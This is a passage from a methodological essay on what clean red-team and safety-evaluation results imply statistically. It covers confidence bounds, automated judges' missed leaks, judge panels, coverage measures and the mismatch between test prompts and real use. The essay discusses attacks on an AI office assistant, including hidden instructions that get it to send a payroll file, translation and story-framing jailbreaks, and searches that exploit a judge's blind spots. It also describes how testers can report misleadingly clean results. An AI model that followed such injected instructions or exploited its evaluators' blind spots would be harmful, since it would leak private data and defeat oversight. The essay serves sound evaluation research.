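*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to claims that a model lacks a capability. It fixes a threshold rate and asks whether the number of successes in $n$ independent trials is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below the threshold. When there are no successes, the exact bound answers this. The paper applies its tests to published evaluations and finds several widely cited ones too small to support the claims that accompanied them.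 Because the tests use a threshold, "absent" here means rarer than a stated rate under the test, not impossible.

Testing several categories at once also makes it more likely that at least one will misleadingly show no failures. Suppose the 600 prompts cover five kinds of private data, with 120 independent prompts for each. If one category shows no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 2.5% at 95% confidence. But if the true rate in every category were just above 2.5%, the chance that at least one would show no failures is about 23% ($1 - 0.95^5$), so a company that advertised whichever categories passed would often be wrong.

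The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the five categories, leaving 1% for each. The bound for each category rises to 3.8%, and all five bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer the Simes correction, which is less strict in some cases. If the company will make a claim only if every category passes, it can keep the 2.5% bounds for the single claim that all five rates are below 2.5%. A category with a higher rate would still have less than a 5% chance of passing.

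To let testers stop early, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test, which recalculates a likelihood ratio after each trial and stops once the ratio is decisive. They report that it takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But no test with a 5% error rate can rule out a 1% failure rate on fewer than 299 clean attempts, because a model with that rate would pass a shorter test more than 5% of the time. The reduction must therefore be relative to larger tests, such as those that allow for an occasional failure.

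Testers have to set the stopping rule before the test. If they instead restart the count after every leak and report only the final 600 attempts, an assistant that leaks on 0.5% of requests would reach 600 clean attempts in a row after about 3,850 attempts on average. The company could then truthfully report those 600 clean attempts, but readers could infer very little about the assistant from them.

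### Attempts chosen in light of earlier ones

The bound assumes that prompts are drawn at random from a specified distribution and are independent of one another. An expert attacker's messages meet neither condition, because the attacker chooses each one after reading the last reply. A hundred of these messages may be far stronger evidence than a hundred random prompts if the expert is closing in on a weakness, or far weaker if the expert keeps varying an idea that doesn't work. The formula gives the same bound in both cases. If we treat the three campaigns as three independent trials of the same procedure, they rule out only a success rate above 63% per campaign. A planted-flaw control would give a better estimate of how strong the evidence from the campaigns is.

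*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test that remains valid when testers choose cases and decide when to stop as they go. It describes the auditor as a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the system will do badly on a chosen group of inputs. If the system meets the required standard on every sizeable group, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however they choose their bets or decide when to stop. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the system falls below the standard on at least one sizeable group.

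When an audit finds no failure, Zhou and colleagues test a different claim, that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a failing group. Rejecting that claim means only that the system has passed this audit. It supports a claim about the system as a whole if the auditor would have found a failing group had there been one. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, but audits that small are suited to common failures. Even 20 independent random attempts without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 14%.

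An attack on an agent may need several steps to succeed. An attacker might need the office assistant to obey a hidden instruction, find the payroll file, attach it to a message and send it. Complete attacks may succeed so rarely that testers start the agent at each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a clean result on the separate steps implies about a longer attack. In one four-step example, the agent completes none of the steps in ten attempts at each. The paper calculates how many step attempts an attacker could make while the chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence.

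If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the answer is at least 169. If the attacker keeps the progress already made, it is only 10. Choosing between these figures requires knowing whether the attacker can resume after a failed step. The calculation also assumes that, whatever has happened earlier in the attack, the attacker's chance of success at each step is never higher than the chance from the testers' prepared starting point. The test doesn't check this assumption.

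## Defining failure and measuring what the judge misses

The bounds calculated so far assume that the judge flags every failure. The braking controller's judge is a formula, so the assumption is safe there. For the office assistant, how far the assumption holds depends on how the company defines a leak and how many leaks the judge misses.

### A rule that a program can check

Engineers often write requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The speed limit from the earlier example, 120 for the first 20 seconds, becomes

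$$\Box_{[0,20]}\,(v \le 120).$$

The box means "at every moment", the subscript gives the period in seconds, and $v$ is the car's speed. Any two correct programs that check this rule give the same answer for the same run.

We can try to write the assistant's rule in the same way. Let $A(d)$ be the list of people who may see a piece of private data $d$. Whenever the assistant sends a message $m$ to a recipient $r$, and the message reveals $d$, the recipient must be on the list:

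$$\Box\left[\text{sends}(m,r) \land \text{reveals}(m,d) \rightarrow r \in A(d)\right].$$

The mail log shows who received each message, and a company with orderly records could supply the lists. It is harder to decide whether a message "reveals" something. A program can search for an exact account number, but it wouldn't find "she earns slightly more than you do". Whether that sentence reveals a salary depends on what the reader already knows, so a judge has to decide, using a criterion written in ordinary language.

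### Four borderline cases

The criterion in the invented report is that the assistant must not send private data to unauthorised people. Suppose two people reread all 600 transcripts and found eight in which the assistant might have broken it.

| What the assistant did | Transcripts | Not a leak if | A leak if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent an employee's home address to a colleague without clearance | 3 | "Unauthorised" means outside the company | It means anyone without permission |
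| Gave an outsider the last four digits of a bank account number | 2 | Only a complete item counts | Any part of an item counts |
| Sent an outsider salaries listed by staff number, then a second email matching the numbers to names | 1 | The judge scores each email separately | The judge reads the emails together |
| Attached the payroll file to an email to an outsider, then undid it | 2 | Only the final state counts | Any attempt counts |

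On the narrowest readings, the count stays at zero and the upper bound at 0.50%. On the broadest, there are eight failures, a rate of 1.3% with an exact upper bound of 2.4%. The last row also allows an intermediate count. In one transcript, the assistant removed the file before sending the email. In the other, it sent the email and recalled it a minute later, by which time the outsider might have opened it. Counting only completed sends of the file gives one failure in this row, while counting attempts gives two.

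All of these readings are defensible, so the testers have to choose one before they see the transcripts. Otherwise they could pick whichever one gives zero failures. Chouldechova and colleagues add that we can't meaningfully discuss a judge's accuracy without a settled criterion to measure it against.

A company could also truthfully publish different failure rates from the same test, depending on what it counts. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *CI-Work*, simulated 125 office tasks in which an assistant had to share some items and withhold others. OpenAI's GPT-5 leaked 11.21% of the sensitive items, but it leaked at least one in 27.83% of cases.

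More specific criteria leave less to interpretation. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested three agents on 12 everyday tasks for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. Where possible, they replaced criteria about "sensitive information" with factual ones such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email" (an API key is a password that one program uses to access another).

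They also marked a criterion as not applicable if the agent never reached the risky step. An agent that fails to find the payroll file can't leak it, so counting that run as safe would reward incompetence. For this reason they set aside between 0% and 19.1% of the safety criteria, depending on the agent, the tasks and the institute running the test. The invented report doesn't give the number of its 600 attempts that reached any private data. If only 200 did, the upper bound on the leak rate for those attempts would be about 1.5%.

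### Correcting the bound for missed leaks

Once the criterion is settled, we can calculate how the judge's errors affect the result. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $S$ the judge's sensitivity and $F$ its false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate defined earlier). The share of responses that the judge flags is on average

$$q = Sp + F(1-p).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula for attack success rates. The first term is the real failures that the judge catches, and the second is the harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Since the second term can't be negative, the true rate is at most $q/S$. The exact calculation for 600 clean attempts limits $q$ to 0.50%. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the true rate is at most 0.50% divided by 0.8, or 0.62%. The bound is 1.0% at a sensitivity of 50% and 5% at 10%, and there is no bound if the judge catches nothing.

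The correction applies on top of the one for related prompts. The reduced sample size gave a bound of 0.94%, and dividing that by 0.8 gives about 1.2%. The same division raises the beta-binomial model's bound from 0.71% to about 0.9%.

By the same formula, a judge that flagged none of 600 responses probably has a false-alarm rate below about 0.5%. A judge that flags so rarely may also miss leaks, so the company should report its sensitivity.

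### Measuring sensitivity

One check is to have people read a random sample of the responses that the judge passed. If they read 300 and find no leaks, the same calculation as before puts an upper limit of about 1% on the leak rate among passed responses. But this result gives very little information about the judge's sensitivity. If one response in 200 contained a leak and the judge missed every one, a random sample of 300 would still contain no leaks about 22% of the time.

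In effect, the audit is a second test with half as many prompts and a better judge. Its 1% bound is weaker than the 0.62% bound from all 600 prompts if we know that sensitivity is 80%. With only 600 short responses, people could read them all. Larger tests need an automated judge, and an audit of the responses it passed must then be very large to find many misses.

Testing the judge on known failures is far more efficient than reading random transcripts. At a leak rate of 0.5%, testers would have to read about 10,000 random transcripts to find 50 leaks. They can instead collect leaks from an earlier version of the assistant or write some themselves, mix them with harmless transcripts, and count how many of the leaks the judge flags.

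Testing the judge on 50 leaks still leaves some uncertainty about its sensitivity. If it flags 40 of them, we estimate its sensitivity at 80%, but a judge with 68% sensitivity would flag at least that many about 5% of the time. To keep 95% confidence overall, we can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two measurements. The clean result then gives an upper bound of 0.61% on the flagged rate, and the 50 leaks give a lower bound of 66% on sensitivity, so the upper bound on the true rate rises to 0.92%.

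The known leaks also have to resemble the leaks that would appear in the test. A tester who invents a leak will probably have the assistant state a salary outright, while a real leak might be a hint or a hidden column in a spreadsheet. A judge may therefore catch every invented leak and still miss many real ones.

### What validation studies have found

Researchers usually validate a judge by reporting how often its verdicts agree with human labels. The agreement rate can hide misses when failures are rare. If 0.5% of responses contain a leak, a judge that never flags anything agrees with correct human labels 99.5% of the time.

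Even when failures are more common, a high agreement rate can be misleading. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two automated judges on 400 responses, and they agreed on 90.25%. Yet of the 62 responses that one judge rated unsafe, the other rated 26 (42%) safe. The comparison had no human labels, so we can't tell which judge was right about those 26.

Three studies with human labels give enough detail to separate misses from false alarms. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses. *SARSteer* (2025) used 500 responses from models that accept audio, and its annotators didn't know the judge's verdicts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared one judge with human labels on 855 pairs of answers. In each pair, the agent had a memory of earlier interactions when it gave one answer but not the other.

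| Study | Agreement with human labels | Failures missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 86.7% | 26 of about 195 (13%) | 10 of about 75 (13%) |
| *SARSteer* | 90.8% | 3 of 186 (1.6%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 95.4% | 4 of 83 (4.8%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 86.7% | 2 of 177 (1.1%) | 112 of 678 (17%) |

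The 9.6% miss rate in the first row is too low. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* divides the 26 misses by all 270 responses, but its other figures imply that only about 195 were harmful. The miss rate is therefore about 13%.

If the office assistant's judge were as good as these, its misses would hardly matter, because even a 13% miss rate raises the 0.50% bound only to 0.57%. But leaks in office work may be harder to spot. When Fu and colleagues compared their judge with the majority view of three employees, it disagreed on 43 items, 38 of which were leaks it had missed. They say it may miss about 10% of cases, but this too appears to be a share of all items, so the share of real leaks it missed must be higher. They rightly treat their leak rates as lower bounds.

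Two studies of agents found closer agreement when the judge had detailed rules. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with human labels on 92.0% of 50 tasks, and attributes this to the clear privacy contracts the judge used. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.2% to 96.8%. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators applied criteria specific to each case and agreed on 210 of 216 agent runs. The judge gave a different verdict on eight of those 210. The comparison leaves out the six runs the annotators disagreed on, which may well have been the hardest to judge.

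People often disagree more than that. The three employees in Fu and colleagues' study had all completed corporate privacy training, but pairs of them agreed on only 81.0% to 88.5% of judgments about whether particular items were appropriate to share. They agreed 84% to 86% of the time on the seemingly factual question of whether a message had used a given item. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), annotators rated the severity of problems in models' written reasoning from 1 to 5. Two annotators gave the same rating 80.9% of the time on average, while the automated judge matched an annotator 84.7% of the time.

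A judge that agrees with human annotators as often as they agree with one another may be a reasonable substitute for an average annotator, but it could still miss rare leaks that one careful reader would catch. The judge's measured sensitivity also depends on whose labels count as correct, so a company should report how often its readers disagreed and how it settled those cases.

### When the judge's accuracy changes

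A judge that does well on ordinary responses may do badly on those that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The labeled responses came from four models whose weights anyone can download, under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges performed only slightly better than chance. When the models received plain harmful requests, one judge correctly labeled about 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

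These figures probably exaggerate how badly the judges would do in a whole test. To save labelling effort, the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, and people considered just 22% of those harmful. This leaves out the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. It also leaves out every failure the other judge missed, so the study can't show how common such misses are. Still, the results show that high agreement on one set of responses may not carry over to another.

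Equal accuracy on two systems doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may make different kinds of errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and a judge correctly classifies about 80% of each one's responses, yet it flags 46% of the first system's responses and 60% of the second's. These figures imply that the judge misses 24% of the first system's failures and 10% of the second's.

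The language and style of a response also affect how a judge scores it. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and the answers back into English. Its success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% when they used a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7% when they used a language model with detailed scoring instructions. The researchers read 50 final responses from one model, and 31 only translated the request. Those were false alarms, but a judge that handles a language poorly may also miss real failures in it.

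*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates agents that operate a computer, describes their runs as especially hard to judge because they can last hundreds of steps, with later steps depending on earlier ones. A judge that is given only the last email could miss a payroll file that the assistant sent halfway through. Baek and colleagues gave their judge the whole record of the run, including the contents of each email-sending command, whereas the judge in *CI-Work* checked only the agent's final action.

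Testers should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each kind of attack, language and transcript length, and again when the target changes. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, takes a step in this direction by comparing judges with policy-based labels on responses to queries altered by 21 attack methods. A judge's average sensitivity can hide much lower sensitivity in one group of prompts. Suppose 100 of the 600 prompts were in languages other than English and the judge caught only 40% of leaks in those languages. Even if those prompts were independent, the upper bound on their leak rate would be 7.4%.

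### When the judge guides the search

Dividing by the judge's sensitivity works when the testers fix their prompts in advance. In an adaptive search, the judge's scores also determine which prompts come next, so a blind spot can keep the search away from a class of failures.

Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest how this could happen. One of their attacks, DeepInception, hides a harmful request inside a layered science-fiction story. The trained classifier counted none of the 150 DeepInception attempts as successes, while the language model with scoring instructions counted 56 (37.3%). Without human labels, we don't know which count was closer to the truth. But if the language model's count was right, a search guided by the classifier would have abandoned a productive attack because every attempt appeared to fail.

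Suppose the office assistant's judge reads the text of emails but not their attachments. A search program gets the assistant to attach part of the payroll file to a harmless-looking message, and the judge gives the attempt the lowest score. Because of that score, the program doesn't refine the attempt and moves on to prompts that produce more suspicious wording. The transcripts may then contain few leaks for an auditor to find, because the program never built on the attempt that worked. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity afterwards can't recover attempts the program never made. Human experts can avoid this problem if they read the responses themselves instead of relying on the score.

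The opposite error can also mislead a search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they progressed and found no clear rise in how harmful the responses seemed to people. One of the attacks used a judge's feedback to improve its prompts. The researchers suggest that such attacks may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes rather than the model's weaknesses.

### False alarms

False alarms from the judge can weaken a red-team test. Many automated searches stop at the first response that the judge flags. If a person later dismisses that response as harmless, the testers may record that the campaign found no failure, even though it used only a fraction of its budget. They should resume the search after each dismissed alarm.

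The more responses a search produces, the more likely the judge is to flag a harmless one. If a judge has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 responses, and the same judge would flag about 300 harmless ones in a test of that size.

Some apparent false alarms come from disagreement about what counts as a successful attack. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 responses in which models had given deliberately wrong answers to harmful requests. Five existing evaluation methods counted between 57.1% and 95.5% of them as successful attacks. The researchers' own method, which checks each step of an answer against web sources, counted 42.2%. The researchers didn't independently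 verify that every answer was wrong.

Whether these are errors depends on the purpose of the test. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer would help someone do harm, but they accept that a wrong answer can still break a policy that requires refusal. Similarly, if the office assistant invents a bank account number and sends it to a stranger, it has revealed no private data, but the company may still want to know about it.

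### Judge panels

Testers often use several judges to reduce errors, but the voting rule determines which errors become less common. Suppose five judges each catch 80% of leaks and flag 5% of harmless responses, and their errors are independent.

| Votes needed to flag a response | Leaks caught | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five | 99.97% | 23% |
| At least three of five | 94% | 0.12% |
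| At least four of five | 74% | 0.003% |

Requiring four votes nearly eliminates false alarms, but the panel then catches fewer leaks than one judge alone. That rule suits a claim that an attack succeeded. To support a claim that no attack succeeded, it is better to let any one judge flag a response and have people read everything flagged. In the invented report, this could mean reading about 140 harmless responses, which is manageable.

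*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models and counted an attack as confirmed only when at least four of five judges called it harmful. The judges came from five companies, and the strictest called 66.5% of the same 6,840 attempts harmful, while the most lenient called 20.0% harmful. Because the most lenient judge often voted no, confirming an attack usually required all four others to call it harmful.

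The panel examined only responses that the search's own scorer had flagged, so it could remove the scorer's false alarms but couldn't find failures the scorer had missed. A company that adds a panel in this way to an unreliable first judge gets more trustworthy reports of failures, but its clean results are no more reliable.

The figures in the table also depend on the judges making independent errors, which they often don't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found groups of requests on which its judges almost always agreed with one another but consistently disagreed with people. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other judges had all got wrong. If all five judges ignore attachments, even the one-vote rule will miss the payroll file. Testers can check for shared blind spots by giving the panel known leaks and counting those that every judge misses.

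## Describing which inputs were tried

Even a perfect judge can score only the responses to prompts that somebody tried. The invented report gives the number of prompts, 600, but includes very little about their content. Engineers who test controllers describe their inputs much more precisely, partly because a search program needs a list of numbers to vary.

### Turning an input into a few numbers

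In the braking example, the tester varied one number, $a$. The full input is the speed of the car ahead at every moment, a curve with infinitely many points. To search such curves, engineers limit the values a curve can take, fix the length of the run, and choose values only at a few evenly spaced times, called control points. They fill in the rest with a simple rule, such as holding each value until the next control point.

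*ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* (Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues, 2023) describes a yearly competition between falsification programs that uses this method. For one engine model, a run lasts 50 seconds. The throttle takes ten values in turn and the engine speed stays constant at a value between 900 and 1,100, so eleven numbers describe the whole input.

How the inputs are described can determine whether a test finds a failure. One requirement in the competition is that an automatic transmission stays in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When entrants could choose the shape of the throttle and brake signals, random sampling found a violation in one of ten trials, each with up to 1,500 simulations. When the rules let the signals jump at most once every five seconds, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials, after about 21 simulations on average. The same restriction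 made violations of the equivalent requirement for second gear harder to find, raising the average from about 4 simulations to 74.

Text has no such compact description. Language models read it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ sequences of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{400}$ made sense, $10^{100}$ would remain. Images, attached files and tool outputs add more possible inputs, and an outsider may control some of them.

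### Measuring how well tests fill a space

Corso and colleagues describe two measures of coverage for a set of tests $V$ in a space of inputs $X$. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball, centred anywhere in the space, that contains no test:

$$\max_{x \in X}\ \min_{v \in V}\ d(x, v),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two inputs. Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread. For a region $B$, it compares the share of the tests inside $B$ with the share of the space that $B$ takes up, and reports the largest difference:

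$$D^*(V) = \max_{B}\left(\frac{|V \cap B|}{|V|} - \frac{\text{vol}(B)}{\text{vol}(X)}\right).$$

$B$ is conventionally a box with one corner at the origin. Corso and colleagues allow any region, but their definition, taken literally, would always give a score of 1, because a region could consist of only the tested points.

Suppose a tester varies how hard the car ahead brakes and when it starts braking, and rescales both to range from 0 to 1. The possible inputs then form a square. The tester can do at most four runs.

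| Positions of the four tests | Dispersion | Star discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out: each coordinate is 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Bunched: each coordinate is 0.125 or 0.375 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Lower is better on both measures. The bunched tests leave a large gap around the far corner, where the car ahead brakes late and hard. They all lie in a box that covers 14% of the square, so their star discrepancy is 0.86 (1 minus 0.14).

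If every test passes and the dispersion is 0.35, no disc of failing inputs centred in the square can have a radius above 0.35, because any such disc would contain a test that passed. Smaller or thinner failing regions remain possible.

Dispersion is hard to compute when there are many inputs, so engineers sometimes average over a grid instead. If the grid has $n$ points spaced $\delta$ apart, and $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest test, the coverage is

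$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta}.$$

Both sets of tests in the table score 0.29 on a grid of nine points spaced 0.5 apart. The grid is too coarse to distinguish them, so a coverage figure means little unless the tester also reports the grid.

Testers also need to know when to stop. Coverage may never approach 1 if it counts situations that no input can produce. Corso and colleagues therefore describe a growth measure, $g = \Delta C / \Delta |V|$, the gain in coverage per added test. Testing can end when $g$ falls below a chosen threshold. This rule can end testing too early, because growth also stops when the tester stops exploring. A fifth test in the middle of the four bunched ones leaves the dispersion at 0.88, though most of the square is untested. Similarly, an eleventh variant of each template for the office assistant would probably add little coverage,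 but a new template might add a lot.

### What engineers can say after finding nothing

If engineers know how fast the search score can change, one test can show that nearby inputs are safe too. In the braking example with one input, when $a$ is at least 5, the smallest gap shrinks by no more than 8 metres for each additional 1 m/s² of braking. The run at $a = 7$ has a smallest gap of 5.2 metres, so the gap can't reach zero before $a = 7.65$, and the values in between are safe too.

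Usually engineers don't know the rate of change, but they can still assume that the score changes smoothly. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, combine this assumption with a coverage measure. They divide the input space into $l$ equal cells, count the number $N_c$ that contain at least one test, and define cell occupancy as

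$$H_c = \frac{\log N_c}{\log l}.$$

One experiment varied the angle of a car's accelerator pedal at ten control points. Each angle ranged from 0 to 40 in steps of 4, which gives $10^{10}$ cells. The logarithms keep the measure from being tiny, but they also make it easy to misread. Tests in 10,000 of these cells would give an occupancy of 0.4, even though they reached only one cell in a million.

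Adimoolam and colleagues' program places new tests in empty cells, favouring regions with low scores or few tests, and then searches more closely around the lowest scores. They prove that it eventually finds a counterexample, if one exists, provided that the cells are small enough, the system's output changes continuously with its input, and the counterexample is surrounded by inputs that also fail. The required cell size can't be known in advance, because it depends on the size of a failing region that nobody has found yet. In ten dimensions, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 1,024.

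In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) address what an engineer can conclude when a search finds nothing. Their program divides the input space into boxes and fits a Gaussian process to the scores in each one. This statistical model predicts the score at untested inputs and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The program labels a box safe if even the pessimistic predictions are above zero, and failing if even the optimistic ones are below zero. It splits the remaining boxes and tests them further, then estimates the share of the input space that fails.

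The researchers applied Part-X to a simulated F-16 fighter with an automatic system that must keep it above the ground for 15 seconds. The inputs were the aircraft's starting roll, pitch and yaw. From a starting altitude of 2,338.4 feet, 250,000 random simulations produced no crash, although in one the aircraft cleared the ground by less than an inch. The researchers ran Part-X 50 times, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and four of those runs found a crash. Part-X estimated the failing share of the input space at about 3.3 in a million, with an upper bound of 9.3 in a million. The random simulations alone would give an upper bound of about 12 in a million.

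From 2,350 feet, neither method found a crash. Part-X estimated a failing share of about four in a billion, with a range that included zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call this inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether so small a share is tolerable. This estimate is still more useful than a report that the search found nothing, because it indicates how large the failing region might be and which boxes are most worth testing next.

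They also wrongly describe the failing share as the probability that a failing input exists. Four runs from 2,338.4 feet found such inputs, so they certainly exist. The share equals the chance of a crash only if every combination of starting angles is equally likely.

Part-X's guarantees assume a bounded input space, a score that varies smoothly within each region, and a Gaussian process whose parameters are known and whose predictions have passed a check. They also assume that the system responds the same way each time to the same input. The F-16 problem has three inputs, and Pedrielli and colleagues leave to later work how well the method handles many more.

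### Why these methods fail for text

A safe response to one prompt doesn't rule out failures on similar prompts, whereas the run at $a = 7$ ruled them out for values up to 7.65. If a user asks the office assistant to send the payroll file to the finance director, changing one letter of the email address could send it to a stranger. "Include the salaries" and "don't include the salaries" differ by one word but call for opposite actions.

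Measuring distance by meaning, using embeddings, doesn't solve this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Two requests about the same payroll file will probably have similar embeddings even if only one of them leads to a leak. Kaur points to published attacks that restate a request in the past tense, in another language, in code or as role-play, and argues that refusing one wording doesn't show that a model will avoid the harm itself. A past-tense version keeps the topic and most of the words, so it should be close to the original by any reasonable measure.

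Similar prompts often get similar responses, which is why the bounds for the 60 templates had to allow for correlation. This similarity helps in estimating how often the assistant fails, but not in showing that no failure exists, because an attacker looks for the exceptions.

The number of dimensions is also a problem. The embedding model that Kaur used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, represents each text as 384 numbers. Dividing the range of each number in half creates more than $10^{115}$ cells, and 600 prompts can occupy at most 600 of them. Many of the cells may not correspond to any text, in which case no set of prompts could bring coverage close to 1.

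### Substitutes for language models

Testers of language models therefore use cruder descriptions, such as a grid with topics down the side and attack techniques along the top. Suppose the company sorts its 60 templates into such a grid.

| Private data | Direct request | False claim of authority | Role-play | Translation or code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 14 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 30 |
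| Home addresses | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Bank details | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Salaries | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Medical notes | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The grid shows which combinations the testers thought of and how much effort each received. Fifteen of the 20 cells have at least one template, but half of the templates concern customer records. The 60 prompts about salaries come from six templates with ten variants each. If those prompts are independent, the upper bound on the rate of flagged salary leaks is 4.9%. If all the variants of a template always get the same result, the bound is 39%. A grid can't show a row or column that nobody thought to include, such as instructions hidden in an email.

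A program can cluster prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, without labels that people choose in advance, and testers can then count how many clusters they have tried. If they cluster their prompts together with requests from the assistant's logs, they can see which common requests have no test nearby. The results depend on the embedding model and the number of clusters. The count measures variety of subject and wording, and a cluster in which one prompt got a safe response may still contain another that causes a leak.

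A diversity score summarizes the whole set as one number, often the average dissimilarity between pairs of prompts. This can hide a lot of repetition. Suppose the 600 prompts were 300 copies each of two messages with nothing in common. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average dissimilarity would be about 0.5, even though the testers had tried only two messages. Testers could also raise the score by adding recipes and weather questions, which would reveal nothing about leaks.

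Kaur recommends reporting two other figures, which measure the model's behaviour and not just the prompts. One is how consistently the model responds to different wordings of the same request. The other is the gap between the success rates of known and new attacks. If the model resists known attacks but often fails against new ones, its clean result on the known ones is little help in predicting what the next attacker will achieve.

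### Test prompts and real requests

A varied test can still differ from what people send. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity by weighted word counts and by embeddings.

| Comparison | By word counts | By embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
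| Test prompts with user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The test prompts are more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. Part of this gap may reflect how varied ordinary requests are, since two random user queries probably have little in common either. But Kaur also found a separation with two measures that compare whole distributions. By her figures, the two test sets are about as far from each other as from the user queries. This fits her conclusion that the two sets don't jointly represent real use, but fits less well with her description of them as partly redundant.

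Her more general argument doesn't depend on these measurements. Let $Q$ be the distribution of test prompts, $P$ the distribution of real requests, and $h$ a function that equals 1 when a request leads to harm and 0 otherwise. A clean result limits the average of $h$ under $Q$. The average under $P$ could still be close to 1, because the harmful requests could all be of a kind that is common in use and almost absent from the test. For instance, forwarding a long email thread could always cause a leak, and the 600 prompts might not include any such request.

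To say anything about real use, the company needs a linking assumption, meaning a stated relation between $P$ and $Q$. One possibility is that no request is more than $c$ times as likely in use as in the test. In that case,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h] \le c\,\mathbb{E}_Q[h].$$

With $c = 10$, an upper bound of 0.50% on the test distribution becomes 5.0% in use. No value of $c$ is large enough to cover requests that the test could not have produced, so the assumption is hard to defend for a test built from 60 templates, unless the company can argue that its templates represent whole classes of requests.

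Kaur notes that her comparison doesn't show how far the test sets are from real attacks, because the user queries represent mostly ordinary use. A good set of attack prompts might closely resemble what attackers send while being very different from everyday requests, as its designers intend. Checking whether the test sets resemble real attacks would take a large collection of such attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public. She considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

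### The missing coverage statement

The invented report could have included a short statement of what the testers tried and left out. With the counts from the grid, it might read:

> Our testers wrote 60 templates to provoke leaks and made ten variants of each. Thirty templates ask for customer records, 12 for home addresses, eight for bank details, six for salaries and four for medical notes. We did not try role-play to get salaries or medical notes, or translated or coded requests for salaries, medical notes or bank details. Each prompt was a single typed message. We did not test instructions hidden in emails, files, images or tool output. We have not compared the prompts with the assistant's logs or with real attacks, so we make no claim about the leak rate in use. For prompts that our testers might write in the same way, the upper bound on the rate of flagged leaks is 0.50% if all 600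 results are independent and 4.9% if variants of the same template always give the same result.

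## Comparing the test with multi-turn, long-context and agentic use

Every prompt in the invented report opened a fresh conversation, so the 600 results describe only the assistant's first reply. Its users will also send follow-up messages, ask it to read documents and leave it to finish tasks alone, and some failures may appear only later in such use. Control engineers test whole runs for the same reason. In the braking example, the gap stays at 10 metres or more for the first second whatever the car ahead does, so a tester who ended every run after one second would never record a crash.

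### What the first reply leaves out

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write a model's reply at turn $t$ as

$$r_t = \mathcal{M}(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the latest prompt and $H_{t-1}$ is everything that both sides have written so far. A single-turn test leaves the history empty and varies only $q_1$. For an agent, the history also contains the documents it has read, the output of its tools and any notes it keeps between sessions. Its actions also change things outside the conversation, which affects what it finds at the next step.

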